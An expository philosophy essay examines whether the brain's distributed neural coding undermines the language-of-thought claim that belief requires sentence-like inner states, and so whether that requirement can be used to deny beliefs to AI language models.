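# Does the brain's distributed coding undercut the demand that believing machines have sentence-like inner states?

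## Beliefs, mental sentences and distributed codes

The language of thought hypothesis is the proposal that thinking takes place in an inner medium with its own words and sentences. Some philosophers go further and hold that belief requires such sentences, and so deny that artificial neural networks believe anything. The parity argument is the reply that human brains would fail the same requirement. The dispute also depends on a concept from neuroscience, the distributed code, in which a pattern of activity across many cells represents what a single symbol would represent on a page.

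### Belief, content and vehicle

Suppose that Ana believes, in the philosophers' sense, that dogs chase cats. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true, which typically disposes them to act as if it were true. Ana has this belief if she takes the claim to be true and, other things equal, keeps her cat indoors when the neighbour's terrier is out, even if she does not feel strongly about dogs.

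Belief, like desire, is a propositional attitude, a state whose object is something that can be true or false. Ana believes that dogs chase cats, while one of her neighbors may hope that they do and another may fear it. The attitudes differ, but the proposition is the same. Philosophers disagree about what exactly a proposition is, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives a rule of thumb that works for most purposes: sentences that mean the same express the same proposition. For example, "Dogs chase cats" and the German "Hunde jagen Katzen" express the same proposition.

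Those two sentences have the same content but different vehicles. The content of a representation is what it means, here that dogs chase cats. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that has that content, such as ink on paper, a burst of Morse code, or the settings of a row of switches. If Ana's belief is a representation in her head, its vehicle is some state of her brain.

People easily slide from the claim that what someone believes has parts to the claim that the mental state itself has parts. When Ana believes that dogs chase cats and cats climb trees, what she believes has two parts, and she could believe either one alone. This doesn't settle whether her brain state has two parts. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who revived the language of thought in the 1970s, insisted on this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* quotes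 a passage in which he grants that practically everybody takes the objects of belief to be complex, and gives as his own thesis that the mental states are complex as well.

Ana still believes that dogs chase cats while she is asleep. This is a stored belief (many authors say "standing" or "dispositional"), one she holds while it is inactive. When she sees a terrier and the thought crosses her mind, the belief becomes occurrent, meaning active in her thinking. Those who take beliefs to be representations usually picture this change as retrieval from memory. Some beliefs are neither stored nor occurrent. In some sense Ana has always believed that no dog ever chased a cat on Jupiter, though the question never came up. Philosophers call such beliefs tacit, and the usual account is that she can derive them at once from things she does store. If every belief required a separate inner vehicle, tacit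 beliefs would require an endless supply of vehicles.

### The language of thought, and why Fodor tied belief to it

The language of thought hypothesis holds that at least some thinking uses inner representations that have parts and combine as words do in sentences. Philosophers often call this inner language Mentalese. William of Ockham gave the medieval idea its first systematic treatment around 1323. It was neglected for some centuries until Fodor revived it in *The Language of Thought* (1975).

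Fodor's language of thought hypothesis claims that, at a high level of abstraction, we can accurately describe the brain as encoding the sentences of a formal language, Mentalese. The popular gloss, "sentences in the head", can mislead, because the hypothesis doesn't claim that the brain contains literal writing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that Mentalese is not English or any other spoken language, or the inner voice people notice when they think in words.

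A representation is sentence-like mainly if it has constituent structure, which means it has parts that keep their meaning in other combinations. The part that means dogs in "dogs chase cats" contributes the same thing to "dogs sleep". "Chase cats" is a constituent of "dogs chase cats", but "dogs chase" is not, because grammar divides the sentence after "dogs". The word "red" can be removed from "a red dog", but in a picture, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out in its entry on the language of thought, the patch that shows the redness also shows the dog. We can also imagine a mind whose representations have no parts at all. It would have one state for "dogs chase cats" and another for "dogs chase cats and cats climb trees", and the second would neither contain the first nor resemble it.

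Constituent structure makes two further properties possible. Role-filler independence means that a role, such as the chaser, and the thing that fills it can each change without the other. Dogs are still dogs, for example, when something else chases them. Systematicity means that anyone who can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs, even if they rarely have occasion to. We should expect this if both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn based a famous argument on systematicity in 1988.

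Fodor's account of belief itself is short enough to state as a formula:

X believes that *p* if and only if X stands in the relation believes* to some mental representation S, and S means that *p*.

The starred verb is a placeholder for a psychological role. A representation plays that role when the person can use it in reasoning and it combines with desires to produce action. Writers call this "having S in the belief box", though they don't mean that the brain contains a box. Ana and the hopeful child next door have representations with the same content, but hers is in the belief box and his is in another.

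Egan (1991) separates two claims that Fodor's thesis combines. The first is that attitudes are relations to inner tokens that bear meaning, which is all the formula requires. The second is that these tokens have the constituent structure of a language. Both claims are needed to get the sentential requirement, which is that a system believes that *p* only if it has a sentence-like vehicle whose content is *p*. A person could accept the formula and reject the requirement, for instance by holding that Ana's beliefs about her street take the form of an inner map.

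Fodor's 1975 argument for an inner language was based on the state of psychology. He argued that the only remotely plausible models of thinking at the time were computational, and that computation needs a medium of representation, so anyone who relied on those models was provisionally committed to an inner language. "The only game in town" became the slogan. The strength of this argument depends on the lack of rivals, and one arrived in the 1980s with connectionism, which models thought using networks of simple connected units.

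A second attraction of inner sentences, which has lasted better, is that they would explain how beliefs cause behaviour that makes sense given what the beliefs mean. Ana believes that if the terrier is out, the cat should stay in. When she sees that the terrier is out, she concludes that the cat should stay in and shuts the door. A digital computer can make the same kind of inference. It can follow the rule "given *if A then B*, and given *A*, write *B*" by responding only to the shapes of the symbols, and if the premises are true, the conclusion will be true too. If beliefs are inner sentences, they could likewise have effects that fit their meanings without anything in the brain having to understand them. Fodor accordingly restricted his formula to beliefs that play a causal role, under the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". On this view, Ana's tacit belief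 about Jupiter needs no sentence until she reasons with it.

### Four versions of the hypothesis

Systematicity is a reason to think that the representations have structure, while the comparison with the computer concerns how the brain processes them. David Chalmers made this distinction in 2023, in a commentary on a new defence of the hypothesis by Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum. Gualtiero Piccinini drew finer distinctions in a 2025 report on what each version of the hypothesis requires of the nervous system.

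Representational LOT, the weakest version of the hypothesis, holds that some cognitive states represent things in a language-like way. It requires at least that representations serving as subjects and predicates combine into something like simple sentences, and that these combine into complex ones. Chalmers, in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, thinks this "plausible and hard to deny". For example, people's judgment that Biden is president combines a representation of Biden with one of being president, and their judgment that Biden is from Delaware uses the same representation of Biden. The hypothesis requires only that the brain have some neural representations with language-like structure, and it leaves open how the brain processes them.

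Computational LOT adds that the brain processes these representations by computation. Piccinini's *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* uses "computation" in a broad sense. The brain must have components that can combine language-like representations and transform them in ways that respect their content, but the computation may be digital, analog or of a kind specific to neurons.

Classical LOT narrows that to the digital kind. Piccinini defines a digit as a discrete state belonging to one of finitely many types that the system can reliably tell apart, and digits follow one another in a definite order. A classical brain would therefore need a finite stock of basic symbols, rules for combining them, a way to keep them in order, and components that operate directly on them. Stronger forms also require a memory separate from the processors, or programs stored in that memory that control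 the processors.

Nonclassical LOT keeps language-like structure and computation but drops the claim that the brain computes over digits. Cursive script, for example, encodes English even though its strokes vary continuously and its letters run together. Sorting stimuli into sharp categories does not require digits either. Animals respond to a smooth range of stimuli as if it had a boundary in the middle, and Piccinini notes that the neural activity behind this is typically graded. On this version, the brain's ordinary graded activity is enough, provided it can carry the structure of a sentence.

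The labels can mislead anyone who reads both Chalmers and Piccinini. Chalmers reserves "computational LOT" for what Piccinini calls classical LOT, and he tests for it differently, by asking whether the smallest items that carry meaning are also the smallest items on which the computation operates. In a traditional AI program they are, since the symbol DOG means dog and the program's rules apply to DOG as a whole, not to its parts. The two tests usually agree, but they seem to disagree about a system by Steven Piantadosi, which builds its concepts out of two primitive operations, called S and K, that lie below the level of representation. Chalmers counts it as nonclassical for that reason, yet it is made of discrete symbols and would look classical on the digital test alone. Here "classical" means digital, as in Piccinini, and "computational" has his broad sense.

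Both men reject the classical version and accept something weaker, though Piccinini's conclusion is narrow. He thinks the evidence supports language-like representation only in thinking that is bound up with natural language, such as inner speech. Whether a brain meets the sentential requirement therefore depends largely on which version the requirement assumes. Demanding digital symbols is much stricter than demanding structure of some sort, and a brain might have the structure without the symbols.

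### Local, sparse and distributed codes

So far we have used "vehicle" without specifying what it is physically, which is a question for neuroscience. Four imaginary neurons, each either on (1) or off (0), can illustrate what a vehicle might be. Real neurons are more complicated, but this simplification makes the arithmetic easier.

In a local code one unit stands for one item. Neuron 1 is on for cat, neuron 2 for dog, and so on, which gives four neurons room for four items. In a distributed code, also called a population code, a pattern over many units represents each item, and each unit takes part in representing many items. Here is a small one:

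| Item | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No single neuron identifies dog. Neuron 1 is also on for cat, and neuron 3 is also on for car, so only the two together identify dog. Neuron 1 happens to match a named category, animals, but English has no word for the grouping of dogs and cars that neuron 3 matches.

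Neuron 2 is on only for cat in the table because the table has just three items. Four neurons allow six patterns with exactly two neurons on. When all six are used, each neuron is on in three of them, so no neuron identifies an item by itself. An experimenter who tested only cats, dogs and cars would mistake neuron 2 for a dedicated cat cell.

If any number of the four neurons may be on, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 patterns, including the one in which all are silent. The advantage over a local code grows very fast with the number of neurons. A hundred neurons can hold 100 items in a local code, but they have about 10³⁰ possible patterns.

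In a sparse code, which lies between these extremes, only a small share of the units is active for any one item. If five of a hundred neurons are active at a time, there are 75,287,520 possible patterns, and each neuron is active in one in twenty of them. Such a code is both sparse and distributed, so evidence that few neurons respond to a given item is not by itself evidence of a local code.

Distributed codes can become ambiguous when two items are active together. In the local code, cat and dog together give 1100, which clearly identifies both. In the distributed code, they give 1110, but so would cat together with whatever 0110 stands for.

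The example also shows where distributed codes conflict with the classical picture. In the table, the whole pattern 1010 means "dog", but the connections between neurons act on one neuron at a time, and no single neuron means "dog". The computation therefore operates on units smaller than those that carry meaning. Chalmers calls this subsymbolic computation, and by his test it is incompatible with classical LOT.

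Distributed coding is compatible with representational LOT, however. Let 1010 stand for "dogs", 0101 for "chase" and 1100 for "cats". The sequence 1010, 0101, 1100 then represents "dogs chase cats" with three separate constituents, each a distributed pattern, and swapping the outer two yields "cats chase dogs". A code can therefore be both distributed and sentence-like. Whether anything in the brain is both is an empirical question.

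### What a language model has inside

A language model is an artificial neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. It consists of simple units called nodes, each with a level of activation, and weighted connections that determine how strongly each node affects the next. The activations arise while the model is processing a text and change with every new input. The weights are numbers fixed by training, and they persist when the model is idle. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) proposes that if such a network has propositional attitudes at all, occurrent ones would lie in its activations and stored ones in its weights. The activations are distributed in the sense of the table above, because the model represents a word as a long list of numbers, and a single position in the list often has no clear meaning. The weights are distributed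 too, because of how they work. Suppose that the four neurons belonged to a network that had learned that dogs bark. The pattern for dog can influence later nodes only through the connections that leave neurons 1 and 3, so what the network has learned about dogs must involve several weights. But neuron 1 is also on for cat, and any change to its outgoing weights that alters what follows from "dog" is liable to alter what follows from "cat". Each fact thus depends on many weights that each serve many facts, although this reasoning does not settle how tightly the weights behind one fact cluster in a particular part of the network.

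## The parity argument step by step

### What critics ask of machines

In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn posed a dilemma for neural networks. As Millière and Buckner describe it in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), either a network fails to capture the systematicity of thought and its productivity (our ability to form endless new thoughts from a limited stock of parts), or it captures them merely by implementing a classical symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted networks because a network, unlike a classical program, learns statistical regularities by adjusting its connections and has no built-in machinery for picking out a meaningful part and operating on it.

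That dilemma is about how to explain human thinking, but it becomes an argument against machine belief when combined with Fodor's view of belief. If believing that dogs chase cats requires an inner sentence with a part that means dogs, and a network has no such parts, then the network doesn't believe that dogs chase cats, whatever it prints on the screen.

Some accounts of reasoning make a similar demand. Millière and Buckner describe one by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who define a "bare inferential transition" as a step of thought that applies a logical rule, meant to preserve truth, to inputs with language-like constituent structure. A system without inner sentences could not make this kind of inference.

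A newer demand resembles the old one but has a different purpose. In *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, Soru (2026) conjectures that language models can't scale to superhuman intelligence while their knowledge consists of statistical associations between strings of text. Knowledge must instead take the form of "propositions with stable identity", each with a degree of belief that obeys the laws of probability. In one of the paper's examples, a security camera has to decide whether the figure at the gate is a courier or a burglar. If the household cancels its parcel order, exactly one stored probability changes in Soru's proposed system, and the estimate that the visitor is a burglar changes with it. An insurance claim in German and another in Portuguese would also update the same item. In a language model, on this account, confidence attaches to phrasings, so a paraphrase can shift it, and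 nobody can revise one belief in isolation.

This is a claim about capability. Soru doesn't deny that language models have beliefs, and describes them as "subsymbolic". Soru also allows any physical substrate and grants that fragments of the required organisation may already exist in a model's weights. Soru says a pure language model would refute the conjecture if it kept its degrees of belief coherent under paraphrase and translation, and combined them correctly across cases that follow from one another. A model could do this without having anything sentence-like inside. Even if human brains lack stable propositions, that wouldn't count against the conjecture, because the conjecture is about what it takes to surpass people. The parity argument is a reply to the older demand, which makes sentence-like states a condition of believing anything at all.

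### Four claims that cannot all be true

We can set the argument out as four premises, each of which has some initial appeal:

1. Belief requires sentence-like vehicles.
2. Human brains use distributed population codes.
3. Such codes are not sentence-like vehicles.
4. People have beliefs.

Ana, for example, believes that dogs chase cats. Premise 2 implies that the vehicle of this belief in her brain is a distributed pattern, and premise 3 implies that this pattern is not sentence-like. Premise 1 then implies that Ana doesn't believe that dogs chase cats. The same reasoning applies to all her other beliefs and to everyone else's, so the first three premises imply that no one believes anything, which contradicts premise 4.

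We can't decide by logic alone which premise to give up, since any three of them imply that the remaining one is false. Someone who makes the parity argument gives up premise 1, the sentential requirement. Their reason is that we are much surer that Ana believes that dogs chase cats than of any theory about the format of her brain states, so if the two conflict, we should give up the theory.

Eliminativists give up premise 4. Defenders of the language of thought usually reject premise 3, because they hold that patterns of neural activity implement inner sentences. Rejecting premise 2 means disputing the neuroscience, for example by arguing that the brain dedicates single neurons to single concepts. To show that people meet the requirement, an opponent of premise 2 would also have to show that the brain's actual code has sentence-like structure. A single neuron that stood for the whole proposition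 that dogs chase cats would lack that structure, because no part of it would mean dogs.

A population code is a pattern of activity, but Ana's stored beliefs presumably depend on the connections between her neurons. The argument covers stored beliefs only if premise 2 also holds for those connections, so that many connections contribute to each belief and each connection contributes to many beliefs. This is plausible, but recordings of neurons firing don't establish it directly.

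The bigger difficulty is that "sentence-like" has to mean the same thing in premises 1 and 3. Suppose first that it means made of discrete, digital symbols, as in the classical version of the language of thought. Premise 3 is fairly plausible on this reading, because neural activity is typically graded. But a philosopher who accepts premise 1 because beliefs need structure may see no reason why that structure must be made of such symbols.

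Now suppose that "sentence-like" means only having reusable parts that combine as words do. Premise 1 is then easier to accept, but premise 3 is false as a general claim about distributed codes, as the four-neuron code for "dogs chase cats" showed. Premise 3 has to be the factual claim that the codes people's brains actually use for beliefs lack this sort of structure. It would be a mistake to conclude from the brain's lack of digital symbols that belief needs no structure of any kind, because that inference relies on two different meanings of "sentence-like".

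### A strong conclusion and a weak one

The strong version of the parity argument concludes that the sentential requirement is false. It succeeds only if premises 2, 3 and 4 are all true and "sentence-like" keeps one meaning throughout. If neuroscientists found that human population codes have constituent structure, the strong version would fail on the looser reading of "sentence-like", and the requirement could still be true.

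The weak version concludes only that distributed coding counts against belief in machines exactly as much as it counts against belief in people. A critic might look inside a language model, find that its representation of dogs is spread over thousands of numbers, and infer that it contains no sentences and therefore no beliefs. If the critic found the same kind of spread in Ana's brain, they could draw the same inference about her. Anyone who rejects the conclusion about Ana needs a further reason to accept it about the model.

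People who otherwise disagree can accept the weak version. An eliminativist can agree that the evidence counts equally in both cases, and add that it is decisive in both. A defender of the language of thought can agree because a distributed pattern might implement a sentence, in a brain or in a network. Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma allows for this, since one of its two options is that a successful network implements a classical system. That option would hardly be available if distributed coding alone ruled out symbols.

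The weak version still leaves the critic room to object. In a distributed code, many units together represent each thing, but two such codes can differ in other ways that matter. A critic might say that Ana's brain keeps track of which animal is chasing by binding "dogs" to that role, while the model merely has "dogs", "cats" and "chase" active at the same time. That would be a real difference if it existed, but it is a separate objection from the one about distributed coding, and it needs evidence about both the brain and the model.

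Neither version shows that any machine has beliefs. Showing that belief doesn't require sentence-like inner states removes one reason to deny that machines have beliefs, but it doesn't give a reason to think they have any. A small network that sorts photos of cats from photos of dogs may use a distributed code, as Ana's brain does, but we needn't conclude that it has beliefs about cats or dogs.

The parity argument also leaves other proposed conditions on belief in place. Chalmers mentions consciousness, free will, concepts and understanding as things someone might require for belief and find missing in AI. Millière and Buckner attribute a different worry to Goldstein and Levinstein. A language model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt, which makes it doubtful that the model has stable beliefs behind them. This worry would be just as serious if the model's inner states were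 perfect sentences.

A parity reply might also answer the worry about unreliable answers. Chalmers observes that people also give many wrong answers, and nobody thinks this means they have no beliefs. When a model gives no steady answer, he suggests treating the case like what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", in which a person has no definite belief on the matter. But each parity reply addresses only one objection. Even if neither distributed coding nor mistakes rule out beliefs, a model might still lack something that all people have.

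### Who argues this way, and how far they go

Hase, Chalmers and Buckner each make part of this case but leave out at least one step that the full argument needs.

The most direct appeal to human beliefs is in a machine-learning paper, *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021). It justifies talk of belief in language models partly by saying that many stricter definitions "incidentally exclude many real beliefs held by real people". The paper starts from a definition by the philosophers Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak, on which a belief is an informational state separate from any motivational state. Beliefs should also be able to combine with other states and have some minimal structural organisation, and a believer should respond to new information and show some logical consistency. Hase and colleagues point out that all these properties come in degrees. A definition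 that requires too high a degree of them will exclude much of what people sincerely say in everyday life.

This has the form of the parity argument, since a standard that people fail can't be the right standard for belief. But Hase and colleagues don't mention brains or the inner states that carry beliefs. The failures they mean seem to be ordinary ones, such as inconsistency, and a person with sentence-like inner states could still be inconsistent. They also keep a modest structural requirement. Their argument supports testing a definition of belief on people first, but it gives no direct reason to think that people would fail the requirement of sentence-like inner states.

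Experiments by Hase and colleagues also show how someone can set a less demanding standard for belief and still find that machines barely meet it. They tested whether models' answers stayed the same under paraphrase, and whether models that accepted one claim also accepted what follows from it. For example, a model that accepts that a viper is a vertebrate should also accept that a viper has a brain. Models with around 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training) scored under 70% on consistency under paraphrase and had mixed results on entailment. The team concluded that these models had belief-like qualities "to only a limited extent". Such models are tiny by current standards, so their scores tell us little about today's systems.

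Chalmers wants to explain AI systems by identifying their propositional attitudes, and he considers the objection that human psychology may be a poor guide to systems built so differently. He replies that having such attitudes requires neither a language of thought nor an architecture in which belief and desire play fundamental roles. A connectionist system could have propositional attitudes without being built around them. He adds that "even if humans are such systems", propositional attitudes will remain a central tool in our explanations of one another, and he says the same of AI.

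Chalmers rejects the sentential requirement. He thinks that even if people turned out to have a connectionist architecture, we would not have to stop talking about their beliefs. But he doesn't assert that people have such an architecture, and he doesn't argue from how neurons encode information. In his 2023 commentary, he had earlier called it plausible that some human representations have language-like structure. He therefore supports dropping premise 1 without committing himself to premise 3. He also refers readers to William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon, who argued that connectionism and ordinary belief are not so easy to reconcile.

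He keeps belief because it is useful in explanation. If we know that Ana wants to protect her cat and believes that the terrier is out, we can understand why she shuts the door. We could not understand this from a list of her neurons' firing rates. An eliminativist could answer that useful ways of talking sometimes turn out to be false. The parity argument works only if premise 4 is literally true, so a defender who relies on usefulness has to explain why this kind of usefulness is good evidence that beliefs exist.

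A third line of argument concerns bias in how we compare people with machines. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of defining a mental ability by the human case while also exaggerating how well humans perform. The exaggerated picture, which comes from introspection or cultural tradition, portrays people as dispassionate reasoners with direct access to their own beliefs and motives. A good deal of psychology contradicts it.

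Buckner describes experiments that compared the scores of children tested on a familiar caregiver's lap with those of chimpanzees tested with strangers behind Plexiglas. He finds a similarly unfair comparison in the complaint that neural networks need far more training examples than people do. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images per second, so an infant gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of a new toy in ten minutes, and the brain may replay the experience many times during sleep. Buckner suggests that a fair count might run to tens of thousands of examples, where common sense might count only one.

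Buckner does not apply this diagnosis to the sentential requirement. Someone could extend it by arguing that people often notice words when they attend to their own thinking, and so may conclude that all belief has the form of a sentence and fault machines for lacking that form. But Buckner explicitly sets aside whether networks can build new representations out of parts, along with the language-based criticisms he associates with Fodor and Pylyshyn. He thinks that recursive, compositional grammar is probably unique to humans, and that a human-centred standard may be unavoidable for traits like that. He also says that he does not aim to establish that networks are intelligent.

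The accusation of bias also can't replace evidence about the brain. Someone who requires inner sentences of machines exaggerates human thought only if human beliefs lack them, which premises 2 and 3 are supposed to show. If people do have inner sentences, the requirement might still be too narrow, but it wouldn't rest on an exaggerated view of human thought.

The accusation is stronger when researchers have measured how people perform. Millière and Buckner describe a well-documented human tendency to accept invalid arguments more often when their conclusions are believable. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar effect in language models. A critic can't treat this error as proof that models never reason while excusing it in people. We know that people fail the standard this critic proposes, but it is still disputed whether they fail the sentential requirement.

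### If "belief" means the human kind of state

A critic of machine belief could reply that this argument overlooks the meaning of "belief". We learned to use the word by talking about people, so it may name whatever kind of state people are in when they believe things, much as "gold" names a particular metal, whatever its inner nature turns out to be. A machine's states might then only resemble beliefs, as fool's gold resembles gold. Chalmers considers a version of this objection in which the requirements for belief depend on facts about human cognition that scientists may not yet have discovered.

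This reply protects premise 4, because whatever state people are in will count as belief. But it does not defend the sentential requirement. If the human kind of state lacks sentence-like structure, then by the critic's own definition belief doesn't need it, and the strong version of the parity argument succeeds. The critic does gain a separate reason for denying beliefs to machines, which is that their states are not of the human kind. Using a distributed code would not be enough to make them so, just as being yellow and shiny is not enough to make a metal gold.

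The critic then has to say which features of human belief a state must share to count as a belief. If these include the chemistry of neurons, no language model could have beliefs, and no discovery about how it represents or uses information could change that. If a belief only has to be something a system takes to be true and uses in reasoning and action, some machines might qualify. The critic could also require a similar structure of representations but not the same chemistry, and would then need a reason for treating the two differently.

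Chalmers thinks it is chauvinistic to tie belief to the details of how humans work. Martians who seemed in every way to have beliefs might then have none, because of how they worked inside. In his view we don't use the word so restrictively, and if we did, we could define a broader class of "generalized" attitudes that AI systems can share. He also suspects there are several notions of belief, so some disputes over which is "really" belief are partly verbal. This seems right about some of the disagreement, but two people who agree that "belief" means a state with reusable parts can still disagree about whether a given model has one.

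Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, hold that human cognitive abilities should guide the search for such abilities in other systems, but are not conditions that every system must meet. They are addressing a related objection, that human cognition seems the natural yardstick because people are the only undisputed example of thinking that uses language, and language models learn from text that people wrote. They agree that research has to start with comparisons to people.

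They call the contrary tendency "mechanistic chauvinism", which means discounting a machine's success because it works by a different process from ours. Suppose a language model has learned a general method for adding numbers that differs from the one people use. Whether the model can add depends on whether its method works reliably on new cases, not on whether it matches ours. But this example is about competence, and belief may be different. Someone could accept that there are many ways to add and still hold that only one sort of inner state counts as believing.

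Opposing chauvinism is also a different strategy from appealing to parity. The parity argument depends on people lacking inner sentences, as machines supposedly do. An opponent of chauvinism can accept that people and machines may differ, and deny that the difference has to matter. If neuroscientists established that human beliefs have sentence-like vehicles, the strong version of the parity argument would lose a premise, but one could still hold that Martians or machines might believe things in some other way. To show that this is more than a bare possibility, one would need an account of what belief requires in place of inner sentences.

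## Accounts of belief that need no mental sentences

Philosophers who don't require sentence-like inner states for belief must still distinguish a believer from a system that merely prints the right words. Some look to what the system tends to do and feel, or to how well an observer can predict it. Others keep inner representations but describe them as less like sentences.

### Dispositions to act, feel and think

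On Schwitzgebel's view, to believe something is to be disposed to act, feel and think as a typical believer of it would. A disposition is a tendency that shows itself under certain conditions, as salt tends to dissolve in water. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, calls the cluster of dispositions that we associate with a belief its "dispositional stereotype". The stereotype for Ana's belief that dogs chase cats includes behaviour (calling her cat in when the terrier appears), conscious experiences (surprise if the terrier ran away from the cat) and further thoughts (concluding that next door's cat is at risk too). No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. The more of them Ana has, and the more central they are, the more accurate it is to say that she believes that dogs chase cats.

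Schwitzgebel argues for such an account with a thought experiment in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022). Aliens arrive, and we know nothing about how their minds work. One says there is beer in the fridge, goes to the fridge when it wants one, and feels surprised if the beer is gone. Schwitzgebel thinks we should count the alien as believing that there is beer in the fridge, whatever its inner workings, because it has the dispositions we care about when we ask what someone believes.

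The account works best for people who half believe something. Schwitzgebel describes Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to her friends, feels suspicious when he slouches home with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods admits it to her therapist. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described how she is disposed to act and feel in each situation, there is nothing further to find out about whether she believes that he smokes.

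In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) propose that people store beliefs in separate fragments of memory, which may contradict each other. Geraldine could have one belief in one fragment and its opposite in another, and her circumstances would determine which she retrieves. This account fits her behaviour as well as Schwitzgebel's description does, but it also includes a claim about her memory that could turn out to be false.

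This account doesn't require mental sentences, but that doesn't make it especially easy for machines to satisfy. A language model without conscious experience would lack all the dispositions in the stereotype that involve such experience, however sensibly it talked. That wouldn't automatically rule out belief, since no single disposition is necessary, but the model would match the stereotype less well than Ana does.

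### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett starts from the observer's success in predicting a system. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways to make such predictions. From the physical stance, we use the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its maker intended, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has encountered, and what it ought to want, and then expect it to act accordingly. Ana has seen the terrier and cares about her cat, so we expect her to shut the door.

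For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this last method predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense. He regards belief as objective, since the method either works on a system or it doesn't, but thinks we can detect belief only by using the method. The method captures regularities that a purely physical description would miss. Ana might push the door shut, kick it or ask a visitor to close it. These actions are physically very different, but the same belief and desire lead us to expect that she will do one of them. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett describes such patterns as "absorbing physical perturbations and variations".

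Dennett also argues that beliefs seem like sentences because language forces us to be more precise than our attitudes were beforehand. He imagines a customer who asks for baked beans and hears the waiter reply, "Yes sir. How many?" We answer similar demands all day, and so come to think that our beliefs had exact wording all along. Dennett accepts that people sometimes believe that a particular sentence is true, but he considers this a special case and a poor model for belief in general.

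The main difficulty is that Dennett's method works on too many things. He applies it to clams, thermostats, apple trees and lightning, which an electrician told him "always wants to find the best way to ground". Requiring the method to yield many predictions helps a little, since treating a thermostat as a believer yields very few, and the design stance yields the same ones. But the requirement sets no clear lower limit on what counts as a believer, and a critic can object that believing never meant being easy to predict in a certain way.

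### The chess program and Fodor's answer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Dennett's best-known example against inner sentences, from his review of *The Language of Thought*. The designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. The rival program explicitly represented many things, but nothing in it meant "I should get my queen out early".

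Dennett doesn't say how the program worked, but such a habit might arise if it scored a position partly by counting the squares its pieces can move to. Suppose White and Black have each moved the king's pawn forward two squares, and it is White's turn. White's queen can now reach four squares. From the edge of the board, on the same row as Black's advanced pawn, it could reach thirteen. Moving the king's knight to its usual square would only raise the knight's count from three to five. A program that gives this count enough weight will keep bringing its queen out early, although its instructions concern only the number of available moves. A programmer who wanted to remove the habit would have to change the scoring, because the program contains no sentence about queens to delete.

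If the designer's remark is literally true, a system can think that it should do something without having an inner sentence with that content. Dennett expected the relation between people's beliefs and their inner workings to be no more direct than in such a system.

Fodor answered in *Psychosemantics* (1987) by distinguishing the representations a system works on from the rules it follows in doing so. The chess program explicitly represents positions on the board. It also follows rules for getting from one position to the next, but it may do so without representing them. People do the same when they reason. Ana can infer that the cat should stay in without first reciting a rule of logic that permits the inference.

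Fodor's theory covers only attitudes that play a causal role, which he called core cases. The chess program never consults a rule about getting its queen out, so it doesn't need a representation of one. If a human player moves the queen because she thinks "I should get my queen out early", that thought is a core case, and Fodor's theory requires an inner representation with that content.

This is a good answer to the example, but it limits the theory's use in arguing that machines lack beliefs. As the encyclopedia explains, Fodor was looking for states that resemble everyday beliefs closely enough and can support a systematic science. He was not trying to reproduce the everyday category of belief, so he can accept the designer's remark as ordinary speech. But showing that a machine has no beliefs in the ordinary sense then requires more than Fodor's theory.

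Restricting the requirement to core cases also doesn't avoid the parity argument. When Ana sees the terrier, thinks that it is out, and concludes that the cat should stay in, her thought is a core case. If its vehicle is a distributed pattern without sentence-like structure, she fails even the restricted requirement. The argument's premise only has to change from people having beliefs to people sometimes reasoning with them, which is almost as hard to deny. The restriction even helps the parity argument, because if the requirement covers only active thoughts, the argument doesn't need evidence about the connections behind stored beliefs.

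On the other hand, the restriction makes it harder to show that people fail to meet the demand. A defender of the demand now needs sentence-like structure only in the thoughts used in reasoning. These include inner speech, where even Piccinini finds language-like representation. Evidence that the brain recognises a cat through an unstructured pattern would not show that Ana's reasoning about cats lacks structure.

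### Maps and other contents

Other philosophers accept inner representations but deny that they are sentences. David Armstrong, and later David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, proposed that beliefs are relations to mental maps, and David Lewis defended a similar view. Suppose Ana has an inner map of her street. It shows that the bakery is opposite the park, that the park is left of the school, and hundreds of other such facts. If the bakery moves, one change to the map updates the bakery's relation to everything else, whereas a list of sentences would need many changes. Maps also reduce the problem of tacit beliefs, since Ana doesn't need a separate representation for every spatial fact she could state.

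A map has reusable parts, since the same symbol can mark a bakery in one place or another, but these parts combine by position rather than by grammar. Maps have no obvious equivalents of "not", "or" and "if", and philosophers such as Elisabeth Camp doubt that maps contain predicates, the parts of a sentence that describe its subject.

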